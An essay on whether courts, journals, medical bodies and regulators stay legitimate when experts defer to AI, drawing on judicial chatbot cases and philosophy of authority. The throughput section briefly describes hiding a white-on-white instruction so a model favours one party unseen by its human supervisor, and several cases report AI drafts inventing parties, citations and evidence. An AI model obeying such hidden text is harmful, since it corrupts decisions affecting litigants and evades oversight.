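# The legitimacy of courts, peer review, medical bodies and regulators that rely on AI judgment

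## Legitimacy, expert authority and what it means to defer to AI

Legitimacy is an institution's right to decide for other people, or to have them accept what it decides. Courts, scientific journals, medical bodies and regulators all depend on it, because most people affected by their decisions cannot check them. A defendant seldom knows the law of evidence, and a patient cannot rerun a drug trial. They accept the decision largely because experts made it. Those experts now rely on AI analysis that they often cannot fully check either. Do institutions that work this way still deserve to be obeyed and believed, and will the public continue to obey and believe them?

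A criminal case from Argentina raises both questions. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Patagonian province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and taking cash. The prosecution relied heavily on a police officer's report of what security-camera footage showed, and on a forensic expert's comparison of the images with photographs of the accused and of a seized car. The defence challenged both, and the judge rejected its objections in section IV of his written reasons. He had pasted in a chatbot's reply and left its opening remark just above that section: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

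While reading the file, three appeal judges noticed a stray line showing that the trial judge had used a chatbot. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Chubut's rules allow judges to draft with generative AI, provided that a person reviews the output and nobody delegates the decision, so using a chatbot did not by itself invalidate the judgment. The problem was that the appeal judges could not find out what the chatbot had done. Judge Martín Zacchino wrote that there was no way to tell whether his colleague had used it to tidy the text or whether it had devised the legal solution. The pasted section also wrongly described the footage as having been played at the trial. Judge Carina Estefanía added that without the stray line, the court would never have known about the chatbot.

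Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, later reversed the annulment of the conviction. It treated the case as a question about the province's restrictive rules on when a defect voids a judgment, and about the duty to give reasons.

### Two senses of legitimacy

The two benches were arguing over legitimacy, which the philosopher John Danaher defines in *The Threat of Algocracy* as the property that coercive public decision-making must have to exercise authority over people's lives rightfully. This standard definition describes normative legitimacy, an actual right to decide, whatever anyone thinks of it. Philosophers have grounded it in the consent of the governed, in fairness and reciprocity, in the service an authority does for those under it, and in the claim that everybody is better off if everybody obeys. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*,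 the legal scholar Engel (2026) reviews these grounds and draws out the practical consequence they share, that the duty to obey lapses where the power is illegitimate.

Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that an institution has the right to make its decisions. It can be measured with surveys, and it affects whether people comply when no one is watching. In the research Engel reviews, the strongest influence on compliance with almost any legal rule is how people feel officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. An institution's performance also matters, but only to the extent that people notice it. This kind of trust takes a long time to build and is easily destroyed.

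Estefanía's remark about the stray line shows the difference between a court's right to be obeyed and the public's trust in it. If the judge had deleted the line, he would have reasoned, or failed to reason, exactly as before, so the court would have had no stronger right to the prisoner's obedience, but nobody would have had cause to doubt that right. A court can also lose trust that it deserves. Engel warns that transparency sometimes hurts because occasional mistakes become widely known. A careful court that publishes its errors may then lose trust to a careless one that hides them. Polls therefore cannot establish whether judges deserve the public's confidence, and an argument that they deserve it cannot predict whether they will have it.

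A court decision can keep its legal force for a long time even when its quality is poor, as an American case shows. In July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and attributed to the law four phrases that its text does not contain. The order also cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which was put on the docket by mistake. At the appeal hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th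 Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The panel threw out Wingate's later injunction in October 2026 and gave the case to another judge. The state could not enforce the law again until then, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The appeals court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, so Wingate's decision to block it may still prove right.

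### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists divide the sources of legitimacy into input, throughput and output. They developed this division largely in debates about the European Union, whose defenders argued that solving common problems could make up for a weak link to voters. Engel treats it as a description of what makes people accept power, but each source might also give an institution an actual right to decide.

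Input legitimacy concerns who had a say in a decision. In a democracy, authority passes along a chain from voters through parliament to officials. Under German constitutional law, an official who interferes with freedom or property needs a statute that authorizes the act and an appointment that can be traced back to parliament. A language model has no place in such a chain. Estefanía made a similar point from Argentine law, where the guarantee of the "natural judge" requires that a person appointed by the state for the task make the decision. Engel adds that private companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, own all the leading models, so relying heavily on these models gives some public power to firms that no electorate chose.

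How much people value having a say for its own sake is unclear. Engel describes a laboratory experiment, run with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale, in which students earned a fixed sum by tedious work and owed 30% of it as tax. The tax went to one of ten listed organisations, chosen at random by default, but students could pay to join a regime in which their votes influenced the choice. The more influence a regime gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that others would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. The experimenters concluded that the students wanted a say chiefly to direct the money where they wanted. Students paying a mock tax are very different from litigants or patients, but the result gives some reason for care with surveys in which people say they want a human to decide, since part of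 what they want may be the outcome they expect from a human.

Throughput covers how the institution reached its decision, including whether it heard those affected, applied its rules evenly and gave its reasons. Both court cases went wrong at this stage. AI also opens new ways to corrupt the process. In Engel's example, a party types an instruction to decide in its favour in white letters on a white background, so that the model reads it but the human supervisor can't see it.

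Output is the quality of the results, and this is where AI has most to offer. Governments fail to enforce many uncontested rules because they lack staff, and enforcement is often uneven, so some groups get away with violations and others do not. Cheaper analysis could narrow those gaps. People disagree about whether good results are enough by themselves. Much of the disagreement concerns the publicity requirement, which holds that people must be able to find out the reasons for a decision and judge whether officials used their power properly.

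### What acceptance rested on before AI

The four institutions claim different kinds of authority. A court claims authority over action, so the losing party must comply with the ruling even if it thinks the judge was wrong. A journal cannot command anyone, but it offers authority over belief by giving readers a reason to think a finding is sound. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority if it is so much better placed than you to judge some question that you have reason to believe what it says. Many bodies claim both kinds of authority. A drug regulator that approves a medicine changes what a company may sell and also tells doctors that the medicine works.

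Courts earned acceptance through hearings, written reasons and appeals, which depend on one another, since an appeal needs reasons to examine. Zacchino held that a judge's unexpressed reasoning does not count, however impeccable it was. He also declined to rule on the camera evidence himself, because the appeal court would have been deciding the point for the first time and the accused would have lost his right to have a second court review it.

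In peer review, an editor asks researchers with no stake in a manuscript to look for its faults before publication. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiment, so readers rely on their competence and independence, and on other scientists' freedom to criticize the paper afterwards.

"Medical bodies" here means licensing and disciplinary boards, the panels that write treatment guidelines, and hospital case panels such as tumour boards, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a plan for a cancer patient. Their standing comes from long training, tested by examination, and from accountability, since a doctor who errs badly can lose the right to practise. Regulators have relied for their standing on a public record of evidence and reasons, and on courts that can strike down a decision the record does not support.

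All of this gave the public evidence that someone competent had checked the substance, so they didn't have to check it themselves. A signature was part of that evidence. The evidence was never perfect, since clerks drafted for judges long before chatbots did, and one could fairly ask why it matters who wrote the reasons if they are good. But a clerk can explain afterwards how a draft came about. In Esquel, the record contained neither the program's name nor the judge's instruction to it, and the written reasons included a false statement about the evidence.

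To defer to a source is to adopt its answer because the source gave it, without checking the grounds. The public defers to experts. If an expert in turn defers to an AI system, the public relies on a system it did not choose and may not know about. An expert who verifies an AI draft before adopting it has not deferred. Whether deferring is reasonable depends a good deal on the source's track record, the measured share of past cases it got right. Philosophers also disagree about preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them.

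### Three grades of uncheckability

An expert who "cannot fully check" an AI system's work may only lack the time. The checking itself is ordinary. Anyone with a legal database can find out whether a case exists, and the Esquel judge had sat through the trial and could have known that nobody played the footage. Yet Robinson reports that even the corrected version of Wingate's order cited an appeals case that does not exist. More staff, or a rule that someone must open every citation, would deal with most failures of this kind.

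Systems are harder to handle when people can test their results but cannot follow their reasoning. Danaher calls this opacity and separates it from hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data. Disclosure makes a hidden system less troubling, but it does little for an opaque one because the factors behind its output are too complex for people to explain. For example, a radiologist may be unable to say why a program marked a spot on a scan as suspicious, but a biopsy will show whether it was right, and a thousand biopsies will show how often it is right.

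In the worst case, people can check neither the result nor the reasoning. No medical or scientific test can establish how heavy a sentence a robber deserves, or how much risk to a few patients is acceptable for the benefit of many. Experiments can still reveal which way a model leans on such questions. Engel, with Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim, gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death saves five. When the act was pulling a lever, all four models chose to intervene more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge, or giving up a patient who would otherwise have lived, Claude was very hesitant and the other three readily sacrificed the one. The experimenters then told the models which moral theory to follow. Gemini responded well and Mistral somewhat, while Llama hardly changed its answers and Claude was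 hard to persuade on utilitarian grounds. Newer models may behave differently, but this method still cannot show which answer is correct.

One objection is that human experts are opaque too. Engel grants that the brain is at least as hard to see into as a language model, but replies that people have thousands of years of practice in dealing with other people and almost none in dealing with these systems. That reply will weaken as people gain experience with AI. The duty to give reasons seems a sturdier answer. Courts dealt with the opacity of judges by requiring a text that an appeal court could test and a person who had to stand behind it. An AI system can supply the text, but somebody still has to read it and stand behind it.

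The grade depends on the reader as well as the system. A statistician with a free week may be able to check in detail an analysis that a tired committee member can only accept.

### The scale of reliance

Reliance on AI has four levels. The lowest is search help, where the system finds material and the expert reads it. The second is drafting, where the system writes text for the expert to sign, and the third is recommendation, where it proposes an outcome. The highest is decision, where the system's output takes effect without anyone choosing it. A hybrid procedure is one in which a human decides after seeing an AI recommendation.

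Courts have drawn the line at different points on this scale. Quebec judges may use generative AI to search a specified set of sources and to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to weigh evidence, determine an outcome or draft reasons, according to guidelines summarised by the lawyer Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. In the Argentine province of Río Negro, drafting help is routine. BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that the administrative courts prepared 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, with the final decision left to judges. *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* reports that Spain's judicial council adopted an instruction in January 2026 that bars AI from deciding, evaluating evidence or applying the law autonomously.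 The council has opened a disciplinary file on a magistrate who, like the judge in Esquel, left traces of a chatbot exchange in a ruling.

Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate on military drones and applies it to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the software picks people to audit only when an official asks. With a human on the loop, it sorts through the data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials can decline to carry out. With the human out of the loop, the machine does everything. These labels describe who has the formal power to intervene, but Danaher points out that if the system is opaque, an official with that power may be unable to second-guess it.

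A single ruling can fall at several points on the scale. The Esquel judge said aloud at the end of the trial that the man was guilty, before he wrote his reasons, which suggests that the decision to convict was his own. He said very little then about the defence's objections to the evidence. The section answering those objections came from the chatbot, and Estefanía thought he had probably delegated the decision on them.

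## Theory: when an expert has good reason to follow an AI system

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard contemporary account of when it is reasonable to put another's judgment in place of your own, as the Esquel judge may have done when he pasted in the chatbot's reply. Raz was writing about governments and the people under them. Other philosophers then extended his account to experts, and recently to machines.

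### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz addresses "the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another". His solution is the service conception of authority. People already have reasons to do certain things, such as drive safely or keep a shared harbour in order. An authority is legitimate over them if they would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.

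Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out further conditions in Raz's account of authority. The authority should decide mainly on reasons that already apply to its subjects. Getting the question right must also matter more than deciding for oneself, so even an excellent matchmaker has no authority over whom anyone marries. The authority's directive replaces, or preempts, the subject's own reasons.

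In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board has already weighed the reasons for and against allowing them, so a member who accepts its authority complies without weighing those reasons herself. If she only added the ban to her own list of pros and cons, she would be treating the board as an adviser.

Raz uses the track-record argument against treating every authority as just an adviser. An investor has to decide whether to sell some shares, and all she knows about a financial expert is that the expert gets such decisions right more often than she does. If she always follows the expert, her rate of mistakes falls to the expert's. If she only gives the expert's view extra weight, she will sometimes go against the advice, and in those cases she will be wrong more often than the expert.

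Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases an AI system is right in 900 and a human expert in 800, and that their errors are independent, meaning the expert is no more likely to be wrong in cases where the AI is wrong. Both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the other 260, of which the AI is right in 180 and the expert in 80, or 31%. If the expert always follows the AI, she gets 900 right. If she follows it in only half the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 850. Following the AI only some of the time therefore makes her less accurate, unless she has some way of telling which disagreements she is right about.

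In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that Raz's test gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. An investor who would do better by obeying her adviser has good reason to obey, but it is hard to see how this gives the adviser a right to order her to do so. David Estlund raises a related objection to political rule by experts. Such objections are less troubling when the question is what an expert should believe, because a source can be worth believing without having a right to command.

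### Authority over belief

Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* extends Raz's account to belief. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates its main claims. An authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces my other reasons on the matter. I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what she believes than by trying to work it out myself. A second version of the test requires instead that the borrowed belief be more likely to survive my own later reflection.

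Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that authorities preempt but thinks that the track-record argument fails to show it. One reason is that a source can be more reliable than the person relying on it and still be unreliable. Keren imagines Al, who knows that he is very likely to be wrong about some question and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al should not believe what Sue tells him. An AI system that outperforms tired experts on a question that nearly everyone gets wrong is in Sue's position.

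Keren's other objection is that the investor has two options, selling or not selling, whereas a believer has three, because she can also suspend judgment. In the example above, an expert who suspends judgment in all 260 disagreements has 740 answers, 20 of them wrong, compared with 100 wrong answers if she always follows the AI. But she also gives up 180 right answers that the AI would have given her, so whether she gains depends on how much worse a false belief is than no belief.

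Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgment too, and that people do best to follow the authority in both belief and suspension of judgment. That seems right for an AI system that reliably indicates when its answer is uncertain, but it does not help with one that always returns a yes or a no. Institutions also differ in how much they can delay a decision. A tumour board can order another test and an editor can find a third reviewer, but a criminal trial has to end with a verdict.

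Keren argues that a law telling everyone to drive on the left creates a duty that nobody had before, whereas an expert cannot create good reasons for belief and can only pass on those she already has. Keren concludes that believing on authority requires grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons of her own. With an opaque AI system, those grounds are hard to find except in its record of results.

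Philosophers also dispute whether authority requires telling someone what to do or believe. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, points out that someone who copies a neighbour's gardening methods is not obeying the neighbour, who has not told him to do anything. Zagzebski replies that a person who knows better already knew better before she spoke. For the same reason, she accepts that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver. She thinks people can have a stronger kind of authority, because it involves trust between guide and follower.

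### Whether an AI system can be an authority

The philosopher Rico Hauswald has made the main case that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) builds on it. A machine can be an authority if that means being much better placed to supply reliable answers. Some definitions also require an authority to hold beliefs and intend to communicate them. Lange finds it very plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this against those definitions.

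Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI can have genuine expertise. They start from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the knower. However, they allow AI "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to a notice of the paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that something that cannot take responsibility or answer for its errors cannot be an epistemic authority.

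Accountability matters to institutions, which need someone to answer for mistakes, but it seems less important when deciding what to believe. Nobody can hold a thermometer responsible, yet its reading is a good reason to believe that a patient has a fever. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would call the thermometer a cognitive artefact and say that trust in it rests on its design and calibration. They accept generative AI as a legitimate authority for a limited task if the user understands what it does and does not do. For example, a researcher may have it summarise articles she has chosen if she knows that it does not verify them and checks the summary against the originals.

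*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis in social epistemology, doubts that stretching human concepts to fit AI solves much. That doubt is probably fair. An expert who avoids the word "authority" still has to decide how much weight to give an AI system's output.

Many people are ready to defer to AI whether or not they have good reason to. For *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people between 2022 and 2024, starting with computer science students in Milan. Those who trusted automation more were more willing to defer to AI, particularly in high-stakes settings such as criminal justice. The finding concerns the authority people grant to AI, and they can grant a lot of it to a system that doesn't deserve it.

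### Lange's case against preemption

Lange sets out two rival rules for how a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial authority within its domain. Under AI preemptionism, the output replaces the user's own reasons for and against the proposition. Under total evidence deference, the output is one reason that the user combines with her own.

The track-record argument favours preemption, and Lange grants that the argument is more appealing for AI than for people. A system in a narrow domain does not get tired, and its accuracy can improve much faster than a person's. But he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine.

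One risk is uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, and a layperson sometimes knows something relevant that the expert missed. When a machine is usually right and nobody can follow its workings, users may assume it has already considered what they know. Lack and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, reporting that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, and that even an explanation with random content can raise trust in an output. Preemptionists have a partial answer. *Preemptive Authority* argues that a layperson who accepts preemption can still reject some outrageous expert judgments, though not simply because they are outrageous.

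Lange borrows the entrenchment objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. People raised in a corrupt community may trust the wrong authorities, and if they follow preemption, they set aside the reasons that might have led them to question those authorities. Human authorities sometimes reveal that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves. Lange thinks that AI systems lack such markers and can also shape what their users see. He overstates the difference a little, since language models do contradict themselves and a user can ask the same question twice. But it is still hard to tell a wrong answer from a right one when both are fluent.

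The remaining objection is that a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an AI's unexplained verdict, as preemption requires, ends up with a diagnosis she does not understand. The problem is clearest when she and the AI already agree, a case Christoph Jäger raises in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). She would have to discard good reasons for something she rightly believes.

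In the 1,000 cases, the AI and the expert agree 740 times, and they are right in 720 of those, or 97%. When they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time. An expert who has only the two verdicts to go on will give the same yes-or-no answers whether she combines them or simply defers, because the AI's answer is always more likely to be right. But if she combines them, she also knows which answers are less certain. If she discards her own opinion, she has to be 90% confident in every answer and cannot tell which cases are worth testing again.

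### When to withhold deference

Lange's positive proposal is that a user should defer by default and should withhold or revisit deference in any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. A program tested on adult chest scans has no record on children.
- There are signs of systematic bias or recurring error.
- A comparably reliable source, human or AI, disagrees.
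- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a patient's remark that never reached the file.

In every other case, the user defers. This looks more like preemption with exceptions than like weighing, although Lange presents it as a total evidence view. The difference may be small in practice, and it matters less than the need for somebody to stay competent enough to notice when an exception applies. Lange uses this need to argue for human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone, and he hopes that oversight will also keep experts' skills from declining. In 2025, he thought that few systems met the standard of an artificial authority, and that well-validated medical imaging tools came closest.

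Overrides raise the institution's total of right answers if the expert is right in more than half of them, and lower it if she is right in fewer than half. If she overrides the AI in 50 of the 260 disagreements and is right in 30 of them (60%), the institution gains 30 right answers and loses 20, so the total rises from 900 to 910. If she overrides the AI in all 260, the total drops to 800, which is what she would score without the AI.

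When the expert disagrees with the AI, she starts from a 31% chance of being right. To pick out the cases where she is right, she needs a sign that appears, among their disagreements, more than two and a quarter times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Lange's conditions are useful to the extent that they pass this test. The expert's disagreement alone does not pass it. She also hardly counts as a comparably reliable source, since she is right less often than the AI. A second AI system with the same accuracy and independent errors would count as one. The two systems would disagree in 180 cases, and each would be right in 90.

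The reasoning so far assumes that experts' errors are independent of the AI system's. But experts and AI systems may well get the same hard cases wrong, and a system trained on experts' past decisions may have learned their mistakes. Suppose that both are wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, while their overall accuracy stays the same.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
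| Both right | 720 | 760 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 140 |
| Only the expert right | 80 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Disagreements | 260 | 180 |
| Expert's share of disagreements won | 31% | 22% |
| Best possible total with perfect overrides | 980 | 940 |

The human check is now weaker. The expert can catch fewer of the AI's errors, and a warning sign must be more than three and a half times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Agreement is also less reassuring, since the answers they agree on are now right 93% of the time. An institution can try to limit this by having the expert write down her view before she sees the AI's answer, because seeing it first would probably make her errors more like the AI's.

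The 50% threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Keren notes that Raz's argument needs an assumption about this, and that it works if the two kinds are equally bad. Criminal law treats them very differently. Suppose that a wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, and that the AI's answer is "guilty" while the judge thinks otherwise. Acquitting is then the better choice if there is more than one chance in eleven that the accused is innocent. If the expert's 31% holds for such cases, the judge should acquit in all of them, even though the judge will then be wrong more often than the AI.

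### Where the track record comes from

So far the figures of 900 and 800 have been assumed. A real institution has to establish them, and even a convinced preemptionist cannot take them on authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment (2025)* points to the tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it tells you on its authority alone.

When the correct answer is eventually established independently, the obstacles are practical. Many published comparisons are poor. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review that found that only a tiny fraction of studies claiming AI had surpassed clinicians had a design that could support the claim. Evidence on overrides also builds up slowly. An expert whose overrides were no better than coin tosses would still have about a 10% chance of getting at least 30 out of 50 right. The record also covers a particular version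 of a system working on particular kinds of case, so a software update or a change in the patients can make it out of date.

Bail is harder, because a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him. Suppose that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of those released fail to return. An AI system would also release 700, but it would jail 100 people the judges released and release 100 people they jailed. Of the 100 it would have jailed, 40 failed to return, which looks good for the AI. But there is no record of what the 100 the judges jailed would have done if released. With the AI choosing, the number who failed to return could have been anything from 65 to 165, and it would have been lower than the judges' 105 only if fewer than 40 of those jailed defendants had failed to return.

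Researchers can estimate the missing figure from released defendants who look similar on paper. But the judge may have held the jailed defendants for a reason that is not on paper, which is Lange's fourth condition again. Researchers can make a better estimate where courts assign cases to judges at random, because lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would hold, and researchers can see what those defendants do. This still gives no data on defendants whom every judge would hold. Other institutions have the same gap. Regulators seldom learn how a drug they refused would have fared in general use, and doctors usually biopsy only spots that someone found suspicious.

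A contested point of law may have no later outcome that shows whether an answer was right. One could score an AI system by how often it agrees with a panel of judges, or how often higher courts leave its answers standing, but both methods measure agreement with people. Scoring a system against a panel can never show that it is better than the panel, because every departure counts as an error, even an improvement. If the system learned from those judges' opinions, its agreement may also just reflect that training. Medicine has a milder form of the problem wherever the "correct" label on a scan is itself an expert's reading.

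People can still check whether the cited cases exist, whether the quotations are accurate, and whether the answer changes when the parties swap names. Failing these tests shows that a system is unreliable, but a system that passes may still be consistently wrong. Placani sees a difficulty here for Raz's whole account. Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, but where the demands of right reason are vague, they cannot establish that following the authority brings them closer to meeting those demands.

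This difficulty affects human judges too, since nobody has measured their accuracy on contested law either, but their authority has another basis. Where the law leaves a question open, a court's ruling can settle it and create a new duty, much as a traffic law does. Keren's contrast implies that an AI system's answer cannot do this merely by being an answer. If a judge examines the system's argument and finds it convincing, she is relying on her own assessment rather than deferring to the system.

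## Theory: whether accurate decisions are enough for legitimacy

An expert can have reason to believe an AI system's answers because the system has a good track record, but that does not settle whether a court or regulator may impose those answers on people. Darwall objected to Raz that an adviser does not gain a right to give orders just because people have good reason to obey. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". If Estlund is right, an institution needs more than accuracy to be legitimate. Philosophers disagree about what else it needs and whether an institution that relies on AI can have it.

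### Rule by those who know best

Estlund made the point against epistocracy, which means rule by the people who know most. The case for epistocracy is tempting, as Danaher's reconstruction of it shows:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure leads to them, and they provide a standard for judging whether a procedure is legitimate.
2. Every society contains people who are better than the rest at recognising these outcomes.
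3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority to decide.
4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

Estlund rejects the third step. In his view, a procedure has authority over people only if its defenders can justify it to them in terms they can understand. Epistocrats may fail this test even when they are right. They may know more than they can put into words, or the public may be unable to follow their reasoning. People may also keep deferring to a group long after everyone has forgotten why it deserved deference.

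The elite need not be a ruling class. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, notes that a group may know best on only a few questions, for a short time, or only when its members pool their judgments. A tumour board fits that description, and Danaher thinks a similar argument applies to computer systems.

Instrumentalists would accept the third step, because they think a procedure becomes more legitimate as it gets better at achieving its aims. Danaher objects that treating witnesses cruelly could then make a trial more legitimate if it made verdicts more accurate. He finds it just as odd to judge the procedure alone, since everyone could get a respectful hearing and the decisions could still be terrible. He therefore counts both results and procedure. On this view accuracy is never enough by itself, but a large gain in accuracy can outweigh a small loss elsewhere.

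### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can do within it. He means the word neutrally. His argument has two premises:

- Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
- Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.

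Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to whatever shelf space is free, so very different products end up side by side. The method is efficient and anyone can understand its purpose, but no worker can find anything without directions from the software. He fears that government will come to depend on software in the same way, through a series of changes that each look sensible.

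Danaher argues that respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they be able to examine and challenge the factors that a program uses, though not every line of its code. He therefore rejects the suggestion that the warehouse workers understand enough, and that taxpayers, too, need only know that a program picks out likely evaders. Much of existing government fails this demanding standard, since few citizens could examine how a central bank forecasts inflation. Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts in this way, but he regards the dependence as a compromise to overcome if possible, and thinks data-mining could make it worse.

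The second premise would fail if engineers could build systems that people understand. Danaher names three obstacles. Companies and governments keep many systems secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each new program interacts with many others. He wrote before language models could give reasons in fluent prose. Such prose makes a decision easier to read, but it removes the opacity only if it describes what actually produced the answer, which researchers have to test by experiment.

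Danaher considers two responses to the threat. The first, resistance, means blocking or dismantling the systems, as the writer Evgeny Morozov has urged. Danaher doubts this is practical, because data-gathering technology is everywhere and people have largely stopped noticing it. He also thinks resistance would sacrifice too much, such as software that can continuously search financial records for signs of tax evasion. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky adds that automation can protect minorities by leaving less to officials' intuition. Zarsky suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from members of the majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher does not go that far, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design could reduce bias.

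Others make a similar case for particular institutions. *When Justice Becomes Code* supports AI in courts where it widens access, shortens backlogs or makes rulings more consistent, as long as AI remains subordinate to human judgment. Albania's government has announced that an AI avatar will choose the winners of all public supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) says the aim is to remove corruption and bias by taking discretion away from people.

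Some of these benefits improve procedure as well as results. Treating like cases alike is part of a fair process, and a court that takes four years to hear a claim has wronged the parties even if it decides correctly. But consistency also spreads mistakes. If one judge in ten is biased against some group, a defendant from that group has a nine in ten chance of an unbiased judge, and can appeal if she is unlucky. If all ten judges follow the same biased software, she has no such chance. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, makes this point about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The head of the company could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another.

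Danaher's other response is accommodation, which means keeping the systems while finding some way for people to understand and take part. He examines four proposals:

- **Human review.** If nobody can interpret a system, reviewers cannot assess it. If specialists can, then citizens and courts must rely on the specialists, and epistocracy replaces algocracy.
- **Enhancement.** Drugs or implants might sharpen people's minds, but any modest improvement would still leave them far behind a system that handles billions of data points.
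- **Watching the watchers.** Citizens could record officials with their own devices. This would give them more data without helping them understand how a program used it.
- **Partnership with machines.** Everyone could have a personal AI assistant to explain the systems that affect them. Danaher points to chess teams that paired a person with a computer, in which top players could be worse partners because they second-guessed the machine too often. He also considers merging minds with computers, which he calls fanciful.

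He ends pessimistically, but with some hope for a law that allows only reviewable systems, combined with enhancement so that more people can review them.

Danaher probably gives up on human review too soon. Estlund objects to experts having the power to decide, but specialists who explain a program to a court only advise, because the court can then refuse to use the program. A defendant can also hire her own specialist to contradict them. Chatbots have made personal assistants cheap, so someone refused a benefit can ask one to go through the decision letter. This helps somewhat, but the assistant can work only with what the agency has disclosed, and its user now depends on the company that made it.

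### The publicity requirement

Lazar reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He argues that power over other people is in tension with their freedom and equality, so using it for good ends is not enough. The powerful must also follow proper procedures (procedural legitimacy) and have a right to exercise the power (proper authority). He grounds that right in authorisation by the people subject to the power, usually through democratic means. The publicity requirement follows from both demands, because any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those in power meet them.

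Lazar supports the requirement with a story about a town that deputises 1,000 residents as litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them, a stranger to you, orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. Lazar argues that if you cannot find out that she is a constable, the town has failed to give her authority over you. He thinks the same of an official who treats everyone fairly but in secret. Equality is partly a matter of how people understand their relations with one another, so people who cannot tell whether an official treats them as equals do not fully have that equality.

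The powerful must be able to explain a decision on request, but they need not explain every decision to every citizen, and an explanation of the whole decision system may be enough. When secrecy is necessary, as in military operations, they can explain the decision to elected representatives in private. The explanation should cover which rules the system applied, what data it learned from and who authorised it. It should also show whether the outcome would have changed if an irrelevant fact, such as the person's race, had been different, or if the data had been slightly different.

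Medicine is the hardest case for Lazar, because most people would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to a worse one that doctors can explain. He agrees, but attributes the preference to three features of medicine: trials can measure how well the treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Where these features are missing, accuracy is harder to establish and people have less reason to take it on trust. He adds that ruling wisely and kindly does not make a dictator legitimate.

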